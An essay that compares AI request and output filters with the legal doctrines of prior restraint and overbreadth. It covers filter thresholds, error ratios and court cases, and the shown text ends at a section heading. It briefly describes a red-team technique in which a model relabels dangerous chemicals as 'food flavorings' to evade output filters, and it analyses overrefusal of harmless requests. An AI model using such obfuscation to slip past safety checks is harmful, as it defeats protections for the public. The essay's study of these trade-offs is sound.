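# Filtering requests versus filtering outputs in AI systems, and the law of prior restraint

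## How AI filters work and what three legal ideas mean

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on almost any subject, including subjects where a good answer could help someone hurt other people, so the companies that run them put checks around the model. A request filter, also called an input filter, checks what the user asks before the model answers. An output filter checks what the model writes, either before the user sees it or while the text is still appearing. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem, in which officials stop speech before anyone can read it. Prior restraint, overbreadth and the chilling effect are three ideas from that body of law that help describe what filters do and where they go wrong.

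### From the question to the account ban

Suppose an emergency nurse has a patient who may have eaten castor beans, which contain the poison ricin. The nurse asks a general-purpose chatbot what symptoms ricin causes and how soon they appear. The answer would help treat a poisoning but would be of little use to anyone who wanted to make the poison.

The request filter checks the nurse's question first. This filter is usually a classifier, a small AI model that reads the prompt and scores how risky it looks. In the design that *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes, whoever runs the product chooses how to act on the score. They can let the prompt through, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. A hospital's assistant and a consumer chatbot could therefore give the question the same score and treat it differently.

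A request filter often has more to go on than the typed words. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, the checks on its Fable 5 model cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. If the nurse attached a toxicology paper, the paper could trigger a block that the question alone would not. But the filter runs before an answer exists, so it has to predict one. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, trace overrefusal (refusing or blocking harmless requests) to judging requests without seeing the answers. They studied models that take images as well as text, and found that a harmful request can end in a refusal, a warning about the law, or real harmful help. Only the last does damage, but a filter that flags the request blocks all three because it must assume the worst.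 The argument is strongest for models that already refuse well without outside help. When a model's own refusals are easy to get around, fewer of the blocked requests would have ended safely.

What would happen to the nurse's question depends on when it was asked. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company retrained its classifier so that far fewer questions about "understanding symptoms" would trigger it, while toxicology questions still went to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback. The nurse's question involves both symptoms and toxicology, so it could plausibly be answered by Fable 5 or sent to Opus 5.

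If the request filter lets the question pass, the model itself may still decline, as developers train it to do. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes this training in two steps. The model first learns from examples of good responses. Reviewers (people or other models) then rank pairs of its answers so that it comes to favor the kind they prefer. The model has the whole conversation to work from and, unlike a yes-or-no filter, can answer in part. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it trains models to give general insight on dual-use questions, those useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, while leaving out the step-by-step detail a novice would need. An answer that helps as far as the safety rules allow is called a safe completion. For example, the model could tell the nurse every symptom but leave out anything about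 extraction. But the model cannot check that a nurse is asking. Anyone can type "I am a nurse", so some companies offer verified access, with fewer restrictions for users who prove who they are and why they need the help.

A filter can check an answer while the model is writing it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built an output filter that scores the answer at each token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts it off when the score passes a set limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that instead monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If the pattern of activations suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or blocks it. Both methods still involve some guessing because part of the answer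 is unwritten. The most likely downside for the nurse is a short wait.

Checking the finished answer involves the least guesswork, because the text is available and a list of symptoms does not look like a production method. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra first uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then sorts the responses by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. Among other things, the monitor restricts help with "growing or modifying a toxin", which is far from what the nurse wants to know. The weakness of an output filter is that it lacks the context of the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could have a model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a filter without the request. An exchange classifier,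 which judges the request and answer together, closes some of that gap. But no amount of text can fully establish purpose, because a timetable of ricin symptoms reads the same whether a nurse or a poisoner asked for it.

Delivery is a separate step, in which the system decides what reaches the screen. On a help page about its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI tells users that it may hold a response for an additional safety check, then either continue it or replace it with the notice "This content can't be shown". The request, the response or the account's recent history can trigger the check. After many risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests, the extra checks may run for a while on every request, whatever its subject. A nurse who had spent a shift reading about poisons might then wait longer for help with a staff rota. By default, Anthropic's products rerun a blocked Fable 5 request on an Opus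 model and tell the user which model answered. For software developers who build on Claude, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that a refusal can come before any output or partway through, and that they should discard any partial output. Anthropic charges for biology refusals even when the model has written nothing, to deter people who probe its safeguards in bulk. A hospital whose software sent the nurse's question could therefore pay for a refusal.

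The last point of control comes after the user has read the answers. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain risk levels, automatically and sometimes manually, and may add monitoring, restrict the account, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. In egregious cases, it says, it may notify the police. Unlike a check on a single exchange, an account review can detect a pattern across many conversations. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" when the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. A Canadian case shows how much depends on the reviewers' judgment. In a letter to a Canadian minister in February 2026, OpenAI explained that its automated system had flagged a ChatGPT account and human reviewers had examined it. The company said it had banned the account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it had not identified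 credible and imminent planning. The account belonged to the person who carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Shankar (2026), in *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting*, reported that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

### Two errors and a threshold

Each of these checks can block something harmless (a false positive) or let something harmful through (a false negative). If a filter uses scores, the operator sets a threshold and the filter blocks anything that scores at or above it.

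An invented example shows what happens when the threshold moves. Of 1,000 questions about toxins, 20 come from people who mean harm.

| Filter blocks scores of | Harmful questions stopped | Missed harm | Harmless questions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.6 and above | 16 | 4 | 49 |
| 0.3 and above | 19 | 1 | 245 |

If the nurse's question scores 0.5, it passes at the upper two settings and fails at the lowest. Lowering the setting from 0.6 to 0.3 stops three more harmful questions but also blocks 196 more harmless ones. At the middle setting, the filter blocks only 5 percent of harmless questions, yet about three quarters of everything it blocks is harmless, because the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful) is so low.

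The arithmetic does not determine where to set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues first decided what share of ordinary traffic to refuse, then set the threshold to match. Anthropic based its choice on the size of the possible harm. It judged that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, so at launch it accepted many false positives and blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. A wrongful block hurts the nurse and the patient, while failing to block misuse may hurt strangers.

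Retraining can partly avoid this tradeoff if it teaches a classifier to tell the two groups apart better, because one type of error can then fall without the other rising. Anthropic says its August retraining did this, and in its tests biology fallbacks dropped by about 85 percent. It gave no comparable figure for missed harm, saying only that it had verified that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content.

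SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has measured both missed requests and wrongful blocks on the same test, BioTIER. Its results for two OpenAI models appear in the GPT-6 Astra card. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and allowed 99 percent of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent and allowed 95.3 percent. Missed requests therefore fell from about 34 percent to 17 percent, while wrongful blocks rose from 1 percent to nearly 5 percent. The models differ in training and safeguards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stricter filter, but the errors moved in opposite directions, as they would if a single filter had been made stricter. Not every missed request produced a dangerous answer, since SecureBio has noted that responses short of a refusal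 vary in risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the best systems on BioTIER refuse over 90 percent of high-risk prompts.

### The legal terms

A prior restraint is an official restriction that stops expression before publication. A town imposes one if residents must get the mayor's approval of a leaflet's text before handing it out. The law professor Thomas Emerson stressed in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* that the American doctrine, which grew out of old fights over press licensing, concerns the form of a restriction more than its substance. A government may be allowed to punish a statement after publication but not to block it beforehand.

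Subsequent punishment is a penalty that comes after publication, when the words have already reached readers. For example, the resident hands out the leaflet, the neighbors read it, and a court later orders the resident to pay damages for a false accusation in it. Emerson added that fear of the later penalty may still keep a person from speaking at all.

Overbreadth is the flaw of a rule that forbids much protected speech along with the speech it may properly forbid. If a city bans all talking to bus drivers to stop passengers from threatening them, it also bans asking for directions. A filter that blocked every question containing the word "ricin" would have the same flaw, because it would also block a nurse's legitimate question.

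A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or inquiry for fear of the consequences. For example, a chemistry student who hears that the library reports anyone who borrows a book on explosives might decide not to borrow one. Chilling effects are harder to find than overbreadth. A reviewer can identify overbreadth from a rule's wording or a filter's record of blocks, but the system's logs don't include questions that people decided not to ask.

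### Two limits on the comparison

The US First Amendment binds governments, not companies. Its text begins "Congress shall make no law", and Emerson explains that the Fourteenth Amendment extends the same limits to the states. When Anthropic or OpenAI blocks a question under its own policy, that is not a prior restraint in the legal sense, even if the mechanism closely resembles one. Constitutional speech rights apply only when there is state action, meaning conduct attributable to a government, and courts and litigants dispute how much official pressure on a company meets that test. Without state action, the nurse has no First Amendment claim against the chatbot's maker. The comparison can still guide design, because Emerson based the doctrine mainly on how restraints are administered and enforced, and a private company that screens everything in advance may run into some of the same practical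 problems as a public censor.

Request filters and output filters both resemble prior restraint more than subsequent punishment, because both act before the user has read the whole answer. An output filter acts later and with better information, and if it stops an answer mid-stream, the user may still see a fragment. The closest equivalent to subsequent punishment is a ban, a police report or a lawsuit after the user has read the answer. But a penalty for past requests can also restrict future ones. For example, OpenAI switches GPT-6 Astra to a more cautious setting for accounts it rates as higher risk, and the model then refuses a wider range of cybersecurity questions, including dual-use ones it would ordinarily answer.

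## Why courts distrust restraint before publication

English and American lawyers have argued for more than three centuries about whether it is worse to block speech in advance or to punish it afterwards. They have relied on history and particular cases and have measured very little, so their work can explain how advance screening tends to go wrong, but not how often.

### Licensing in England

Under England's Licensing Act of 1662, nobody could lawfully print anything without an official's approval. Emerson writes that a printer had to enter each work with the Stationers' Company, which held a government-granted monopoly on the trade, and then get a license from the state or church official responsible for the subject. The Act also limited the number of master printers to twenty, required a license to import or sell books, and gave officials sweeping powers to search houses and shops for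 suspect material, though not the houses of peers. The government had worried about delay since at least 1546, when, according to Meyerson's *The Neglected History of the Prior Restraint Doctrine*, a royal proclamation gave licensers two days to decide on each book.

The Act expired in 1695, and the House of Commons refused to renew it. Parliament kept the laws against blasphemy and seditious libel (criticism of the government), and the authorities then enforced them more often and more harshly. The historian Lord Macaulay, whom Emerson quotes, noticed that the Commons never claimed that unlicensed printing was good. Its members complained mostly about fees, trade restrictions and searches of people's homes, but they also objected to the licensing standard itself. *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process* (Mayton, 1982) quotes their objection that the Act banned "offensive" books without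 defining the term. A licenser with an undefined standard can refuse anything, and American courts still strike down licensing laws for that reason.

In 1769, after England had stopped licensing the press, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". In his view, people could publish what they liked but could be punished afterward if it was criminal. He objected to licensing because it let one man judge every dispute in learning, religion and government by his own prejudices.

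This principle protected less than it might seem to. The US Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to publish false and malicious writings against the government. A congressional committee defended the Act by arguing that the First Amendment ruled out only restraints before publication. James Madison, who drafted the amendment, called the distinction a "mockery". Blackstone was also writing only about the press, as Bhagwat (2015), in *Posner, Blackstone, and Prior Restraints on Speech*, points out. Nobody in the eighteenth century could have licensed conversation, so a right of free speech that ruled out only licensing would have protected nothing. (A chatbot's filters now come fairly close to licensing conversation.)

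### Near v. Minnesota

Meyerson found that state courts in the nineteenth century enforced protections against prior restraint under state constitutions. The doctrine gained force in federal law only with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the first case in which the U.S. Supreme Court used it to strike down a law. That law, passed by Minnesota in 1925, classed any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county attorney could ask a judge to shut the paper down, and a publisher who defied the order risked a fine of up to $1,000 or up to a year in jail. In the autumn of 1927, Jay Near and a partner published nine issues of *The Saturday Press*, an antisemitic Minneapolis weekly. They accused the police chief of graft and the county attorney of failing to act against gangsters. The county attorney sued, and a judge permanently barred the publishers from producing any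 "malicious, scandalous or defamatory newspaper" under that name or any other.

This was not much like English licensing, because Near had needed nobody's approval for the first nine issues and the state acted only after they appeared. Justice Pierce Butler, writing for four dissenters, called the comparison with the old licensers "fanciful" and argued that the law merely stopped a publisher from continuing what a court had already found to be a nuisance.

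The other five justices struck the law down. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for them that a court must test a law by its "operation and effect", whatever its form. To publish such charges again, Near would have to satisfy a judge that they were true and that he had good motives and justifiable ends. Hughes called this the essence of censorship. He also thought that if a legislature could make publishers prove their case to a judge, it could make them prove it to an administrative officer before they had printed anything. Emerson explained that because the standard was vague and the penalty was jail, a careful publisher would show the judge any doubtful article first, and the judge would become a censor.

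Minnesota restrained Near solely because of his past conduct, and the majority held that this was not enough. A publisher, Hughes wrote, "does not lose his right by exercising it". Libel law remained available if the articles were false. OpenAI's more cautious setting for accounts it rates as higher risk has the same structure as the restraint Hughes objected to, but OpenAI is not a government, and the setting limits what the model will answer without denying the user access.

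Hughes allowed exceptions. A government could stop a newspaper from printing troopship sailing dates or troop locations in wartime, and it could act against obscenity and against incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government. He barely explained this list, and Emerson found it hard to defend. Opponents of English licensing had also objected to advance control of seditious writing, so there was no historical reason to treat sedition differently from defamation.

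The decision also depended partly on luck. Two justices died in March 1930, before the case reached the Court. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Near v. Minnesota* suggests that Near would probably have lost before the old Court. The doctrine gained its force in federal law by a single vote, so its authority rests more on the later judges who adopted it and the reasons scholars have given for it than on the decision itself.

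### What goes wrong when officials approve speech in advance

Emerson gave the fullest set of reasons in 1955. He was thinking mainly of officials who grant or refuse permission, such as film censors, but he said many of the same reasons apply to court orders, often with less force.

He first pointed out that a licenser looks at everything, including the innocent and the routine, while a prosecutor looks only at publications that somebody has complained about. The difference matters even if both are equally accurate. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 harmless films and wrongly bans 2 percent of them, or 20 films. A prosecutor with the same error rate who examines only the 50 films that drew complaints would wrongly charge one.

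Delay does damage even when the official eventually approves publication. A book awaiting approval reaches no readers, whereas one whose publisher is punished afterward has at least reached some. By the time the official decides, the book's subject may be stale. Emerson thought delay was especially serious for films because their producers have large sums tied up in them.

Refusing permission is also easier than prosecuting. A prosecutor has to find the money and staff for a trial, and may hesitate over the trouble it will cause the defendant. A licenser can suppress the same work with "a simple stroke of the pen", leaving the author to fight the decision. Emerson concluded that officials will suppress more readily than they will punish on the same facts.

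An author applying for a license also has weaker protection than a criminal defendant, who has the presumption of innocence, strict rules of evidence and usually a jury. A single official, who may be quite junior, decides the application. Courts can sometimes review the decision, but they tend to defer to the official's expertise.

Licensing is less visible than a trial, because a licenser can turn down a manuscript without the public learning that it existed or why it was rejected. Emerson admitted that secrecy has some advantages, since an obscenity trial can publicize the book. He still thought that secrecy made discrimination and other abuses more likely.

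He gave most weight to the censor's incentives. "The function of the censor is to censor", he wrote, and a censor's career depends on finding things to suppress. People who want a work banned tend to be organized and loud, while those who might have enjoyed it are scattered and may never hear of it. The job may also attract the wrong people. John Milton had argued in the seventeenth century that nobody of ability would want to spend their life reading books they had not chosen. Mayton, otherwise a critic of the doctrine, gives the modern example of a Memphis film censor who banned scenes of train robberies, apparently because he had once been robbed on a train. The Supreme Court accepted the point about incentives in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case.

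Emerson conceded that nobody had properly studied the psychology of censors, and he relied on "common experience". Opponents of censorship collected many of the familiar stories and naturally kept the absurd ones. A dispute over a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA agent who had agreed to submit his writing to the agency for review, provides firmer, numerical evidence. *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (Oakes, 1982) recounts that the CIA first claimed that 339 items in the manuscript were classified. It gradually reduced the list to 168, and the trial judge found adequate proof for only 26. An appeals court then held that the judge had demanded too much proof. Meanwhile, the publisher released the book without any of the 168 items. The CIA may have given up some items as a compromise, but it abandoned half its original claims once it had to defend them.

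Emerson's last point was that restraint before publication is effective. To convict someone of publishing without a license, the state only has to prove that there was no license, not that the work was harmful. This helps a government that has good reasons to restrict something, but it makes a mistaken restriction just as hard to escape.

Emerson thought advance control was generally worse, but he accepted that a repressive state could silence more people with severe, ruthlessly enforced criminal laws. He doubted that judges could compare the two methods afresh in each case, so he wanted them to treat the general tendency as decisive.

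The law professor Vincent Blasi raised a different objection in 1981, which would hold even if every censor were able and fair. Someone who rules on speech before publication has to judge it in the abstract, before readers have reacted, critics have answered or anyone can see whether it does harm. A court that hears the case afterwards can look at what happened. Blasi also argued, as Oakes reports, that licensing and injunctions both assume speech is an unusually dangerous social force, an assumption he thought incompatible with limited government.

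Restraining speech before publication can mean guessing both what a person will say and what effect it will have. In *Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad* (1975), which concerned a Chattanooga theater board's refusal to host the musical *Hair*, the Supreme Court stressed the difficulty of knowing what someone will say. But as Oakes observed, *Hair* had a set script, so the board could know nearly every word in advance. Only the show's effect and whether it was legally obscene remained uncertain. Similarly, an output filter has the words but still has to predict what someone will do with them.

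### Two tests on dangerous information

Hughes's wartime exception left open how certain a government must be that a publication will cause harm. The Supreme Court faced that question in June 1971, after *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of American involvement in Vietnam that Daniel Ellsberg had given to the press. The government asked for an injunction, arguing that the documents were stolen and top secret, that publishing them would irreparably harm national security, and that only the executive branch could declassify them, a process that would take 45 days.

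Oakes, one of the appeals judges who heard the case, voted for the *Times*, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account gives a good idea of the evidence. The papers filled 47 volumes and 7,000 pages and covered nothing after 1968. The government conceded that it had classified some of the material too highly. The trial judge, Murray Gurfein, a former intelligence officer, heard State Department and military witnesses in private and found that they had not shown a serious threat to security. Oakes mostly agreed, but admitted doubts about one cable and some material on Thailand.

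The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the *Times* and *The Washington Post*, which had also published parts of the history. It held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying the restraint. Individual justices described that burden differently. Justice William Brennan required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. According to the annotated Constitution on Justia, a legal website, at least five justices accepted that some restraints on publication could be constitutional.

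The ruling let the newspapers publish, but it did not protect them from prosecution afterward. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding criminal convictions on facts that did not justify an injunction. The government's predictions of harm also looked less convincing later. William Macomber, a State Department official, had testified that he could not see how to conduct diplomacy with such disclosures going on. Oakes reports that Macomber later said the Court had decided the case correctly. That does not prove that the disclosures were harmless, but it is a reason to be cautious about confident predictions of harm.

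A harder case came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government sought an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons. Much of the significant information came from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the bomb. The trial judge nevertheless ruled for the government, relying on written statements and secret documents. He said he wanted to think "a long, hard time" before giving a hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

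The judge said the article met Stewart's test, but he found only that it "could possibly" help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. Oakes thought this fell well short of "surely" and better fitted a test that Judge Learned Hand had set out in a criminal case in 1950. Hand wrote that courts should weigh the gravity of a harm, "discounted by its improbability", against the loss of free speech. As a formula, a court may restrict speech when p × H is greater than V, where p is the probability that the speech causes the harm, H is the size of the harm and V is the value of the speech.

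Under Hand's test, a large enough harm can outweigh almost anything. If the value of the speech is 100 units and the harm is a million, a probability of one in 10,000 reaches the threshold. Stewart's test requires near certainty no matter how large the harm is. Oakes worried that when the possible disaster is nuclear war, courts that reason as this judge did will always choose restraint. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it blocked nearly all biology questions at the launch of Fable 5.

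I would not dismiss that way of reasoning.

A government that could prove only a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear attack would lose under Stewart's test, and few people would want that result. The better criticism of the *Progressive* ruling is that p should count only the danger the article adds. If a determined foreign government could learn the same things from an encyclopedia, stopping the magazine from publishing them makes little difference.

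Events soon supported that criticism. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information by a different author, and the government dropped its case. The injunction ended, *The Progressive* published the article, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The ruling is therefore weak authority on how to treat dangerous technical information, but the case shows that restraining one speaker has limited practical effect when others can work out the same facts.

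### The critics and the replies

Many scholars think the distinction between restraint before publication and punishment afterward is a mistake. Thomas Litwack argued in 1977 that the threat of criminal or civil penalties can keep lawful expression from the public "just as effectively as injunctions or licensing schemes". An editor who expects prison for printing a story will probably not print it, even if no censor reviews it.

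Mayton went further and argued that injunctions are often better for free speech than later punishment. In his view, English history gives good reason to distrust licensers but little reason to distrust judges. Judges are used to protecting constitutional rights, and they hear both sides in open court. The government also has to pay for each case, so it will bring fewer of them. Above all, a judge can use an injunction to tell a particular speaker what is prohibited. Mayton compared it to a declaratory judgment, in which a court states what someone's rights are. Under a criminal law, people have to guess what is prohibited, and cautious people will avoid anything that might be.

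Marin Scordato, whom Meyerson quotes, made a related argument about numbers. A general law may deter each person only slightly, but it applies to everyone, while an injunction deters one person strongly. If a vague law leads 1 percent of 50,000 writers to abandon an article, it suppresses 500 articles, whereas an injunction might have suppressed one. Meyerson replied, correctly, that nobody can measure these effects well enough to settle the comparison. Scordato's argument also favors injunctions over criminal laws without defending licensing, which applies to every writer and stops each one until an official approves. Mayton condemned licensing as well. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about court orders, and a filter that screens every user's request applies as broadly as a licensing system.

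Other critics object to treating prior restraint as a separate category. John Jeffries argued in 1983 that courts had applied the label so inconsistently that the category no longer deserved separate treatment. Scordato (1989) would keep the category only for literal restraints, such as the seizure of printed copies.

Bendor (1999), in *Prior Restraint, Incommensurability, and the Constitutionalism of Means*, argues that waiting until after publication can leave victims with harm that nobody can repair, because money cannot fully restore a person's reputation or privacy and a prison sentence cannot restore a country's security. This argument is serious where the possible harm is catastrophic, since punishment afterwards may be impossible or useless. Bendor regards delay as the only serious constitutional obstacle to advance restraint.

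Emerson acknowledged that some publishers prefer licensing because they can find out what is allowed without risking jail, and that the film and comic book industries had set up private censorship partly for this reason. But he thought society would hear less under licensing. A bold publisher who faces only later punishment can print the work and argue in court that it was lawful, whereas under licensing, publishing without permission is itself an offense. Alexander Bickel, another legal scholar, said that a criminal statute "chills" speech while a prior restraint "freezes" it.

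Meyerson's more modest reply was that as long as the law punishes some speech, the limits of protected speech will be unclear, and biased or overeager officials will try to restrict more speech than the law allows. Procedural rules help to hold them back. He agreed that later punishment can also silence people, but he took this as a reason to oppose both kinds of control, and he would keep the prior restraint doctrine if he had to choose.

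In practice, courts have moved some way toward the critics. Judges traditionally would award damages for libel but would not forbid it. Ardia (2013), in *Freedom of Speech, Defamation, and Injunctions*, suggests that this may no longer be true, after a decade in which the internet drew attention to whether money is an adequate remedy. The annotated Constitution describes the modern doctrine as essentially a limit on silencing people before a court has finally decided that their speech is unprotected. On that account, a judge may issue a permanent injunction after a full hearing, but not a temporary one while the question is still open, except in copyright and trademark cases, where temporary injunctions are generally allowed.

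*Near* does not fit this account easily, because the injunction was permanent and followed a trial. But it covered issues that nobody had written yet, under a standard that gave Near little idea of what he could print. Mayton therefore suggests reading the decision as a ban on overbroad injunctions rather than on all injunctions. On his reading, a judge who found a particular accusation false could forbid Near to repeat it, but could not forbid him to publish another scandalous newspaper.

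## How courts judge rules and internet filters that block too much

If Mayton read *Near* correctly, the Minnesota judge's mistake was to forbid too much. Courts raise a similar objection to statutes, which they call overbreadth. Nearly every rule about speech restricts some speech it should not, so judges have had to decide how much error to allow before they strike down the whole rule. Their answer is close to a ratio, and anyone who runs a filter can calculate a version of it.

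### The overbreadth test

The modern overbreadth test comes from *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973). Oklahoma barred its civil servants from taking part in political campaigns, except to vote or express opinions privately. Three employees, whom the state accused of campaigning among coworkers for their boss, argued that the law was so broad it might even stop someone from wearing a political button or displaying a bumper sticker. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. As the encyclopedia entry *Broadrick v. Oklahoma 413 U.S. 601 (1973)* explains, Justice Byron White held that a court should strike down a law regulating conduct only if its overbreadth is "substantial" relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep". Oklahoma had good reason to keep its employees from pressing one another for campaign money, and a few doubtful cases about bumper stickers did not outweigh this interest.

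The three employees had done things that the state could clearly forbid, which would normally end the case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* notes that people ordinarily cannot challenge a law on the ground that it might be unconstitutional when applied to someone else. Overbreadth is an exception that lets someone whose own speech the government may punish argue that the law would silence others.

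Courts let a defendant challenge a law for restricting other people's lawful speech, because those people are unlikely to sue. Someone who keeps quiet for fear of a law is never charged under it, and so cannot challenge it in a criminal trial. The defendant is already in court and has a strong reason to make the argument for them. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky add in *Chill* (2026) that everyone loses when lawful speech goes unsaid, which in their view justifies a remedy that reaches beyond the parties to the case.

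The drawback of the doctrine is that a guilty defendant may go free because the law would have been unfair to someone outside the case. White therefore called it "strong medicine", and the First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes his instruction to use it "sparingly and only as a last resort". Judges are supposed to check first whether they can read the law more narrowly.

The defendant in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), Helaman Hansen, ran a scam that promised noncitizens a path to US citizenship through adult adoption. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, reports that a jury convicted him of fraud and of encouraging two noncitizens to overstay their visas. The ban on encouraging illegal immigration, read literally, might also cover a woman who tells her undocumented grandson that she hopes he will stay. Hansen's situation was nothing like hers, but he could still make the argument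 on her behalf, and an appeals court accepted it.

The Supreme Court reversed, seven to two. It read the statute as forbidding only "purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts known to violate federal law", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Hansen* page, so the statute did not cover the grandmother. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that even if the law reached some protected speech, the ratio of unlawful to lawful applications was not "lopsided enough" to justify striking it down. She also noted that Hansen had found no prosecution for protected speech in 70 years. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had rewritten the statute.

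A court can fix an overbroad statute by reading it narrowly, because prosecutors and lower courts have to follow that reading, although it reassures the grandmother only if she hears about it. A narrow reading doesn't change what software blocks, so if a classifier blocks too much, somebody has to retrain it or move its threshold.

The Supreme Court made overbreadth challenges even harder in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts and required them to explain removals. Two trade associations challenged the laws as a whole. One appeals court sided with them against Florida and another sided with Texas, but both looked mainly at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Court set aside both decisions. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court must first work out everything a law covers,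 then decide which applications are unconstitutional and compare them with the rest. Nobody had asked whether these laws also governed how Gmail filters incoming messages, how Etsy displays customer reviews or how Uber runs.

Kagan gave two main reasons for keeping such challenges "hard to win". They often rest on speculation about what a law covers and how officials will enforce it, and a successful one blocks an elected legislature's law even where it would be constitutional. She also noted that the standard is already easier to meet in speech cases. In other cases, a challenger usually has to show that a law has no valid applications, or at least that it lacks a plainly legitimate sweep.

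Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky think this approach is backwards. They say courts should strike down laws that chill speech unless the government shows that narrower relief would be enough or that it has a sufficient justification for the law. Their objection has force against *Moody*, which requires a challenger to catalog the uses of a law that nobody has yet enforced, while people who fear the law stay silent. Kagan's concern about speculation is also reasonable, since a judge who guesses at a law's effects can strike down a good one. The disagreement matters less for a filter that is already running, because its operator can sample what it blocked and count how much was blocked wrongly.

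### Counting wrong blocks against right ones

Barrett used "ratio" figuratively, because she had no count of either kind of application. Each block by a filter is one application of a rule, so a filter's ratio can be calculated.

Let *p* be the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Let *f* be the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, and *t* the share of harmful requests that it catches. If *N* requests arrive, *N*(1 − *p*) of them are harmless and the filter wrongly blocks *N*(1 − *p*)*f*. The other *Np* are harmful and it rightly blocks *Npt*. Dividing one by the other removes *N*:

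**wrongly blocked requests per rightly blocked request = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt*)**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful, so *p* is 0.0001. Its filter blocks 95 percent of the harmful requests and only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That amounts to 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so even with a low error rate on harmless requests, the filter makes roughly 10.5 wrong blocks for each right one.

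| Illustrative case | Wrongly blocked | Rightly blocked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 95 | 10.5 to 1 |
| *f* falls by half, to 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 5.3 to 1 |
| *t* rises to 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 harmful requests instead of 100 | 999 | 950 | 1.1 to 1 |

Halving *f* halves the ratio, whereas catching every harmful request barely changes it. An operator who wants fewer mistakes per block should therefore focus on blocking fewer harmless requests. The bottom row shows that applying a filter only where harm is more common also helps. OpenAI's two-stage monitor for GPT-6 Astra, for example, closely examines only conversations on risky subjects. If nothing else changed, the operator would have to cut *f* to just under 0.01 percent, or about one harmless request in 10,500, to bring the original ratio down to one wrong block per correct one.

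The ratio's largest omission is that it treats every error as equally serious. If a wrongful block does damage *c*, and a rightful one prevents damage *h*, the comparison becomes (1 − *p*)*fc* / (*pth*). In the original example, the filter breaks even when preventing one misuse does as much good as 10.5 wrongful blocks do harm. The filter is easily worth having if each wrongful block takes five minutes of somebody's time and each misuse would have emptied somebody's bank account. It may not be worth having if the wrongly blocked people include nurses treating poisoned patients, and the harmful requests are for things any search engine would turn up. As with the *Progressive* injunction, *h* should count only the harm that the block actually prevents.

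The ratio also leaves out the harmful requests that the filter misses. A filter that stopped one harmful request and nothing else would score a perfect zero while letting the other 99 through. The ratio doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked, either. A thousand wrongful blocks spread over a million users are an occasional nuisance, but if they all fall on a few dozen toxicologists, those people can hardly use the product.

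Courts have never set a ratio at which a law becomes overbroad, and they could not sensibly do so without weighing how serious each error is. When ruling on actual filters, they have considered how many errors the filter made, along with what it achieved and how easily people could get around a mistake.

### Blocking a million sites to reach 400

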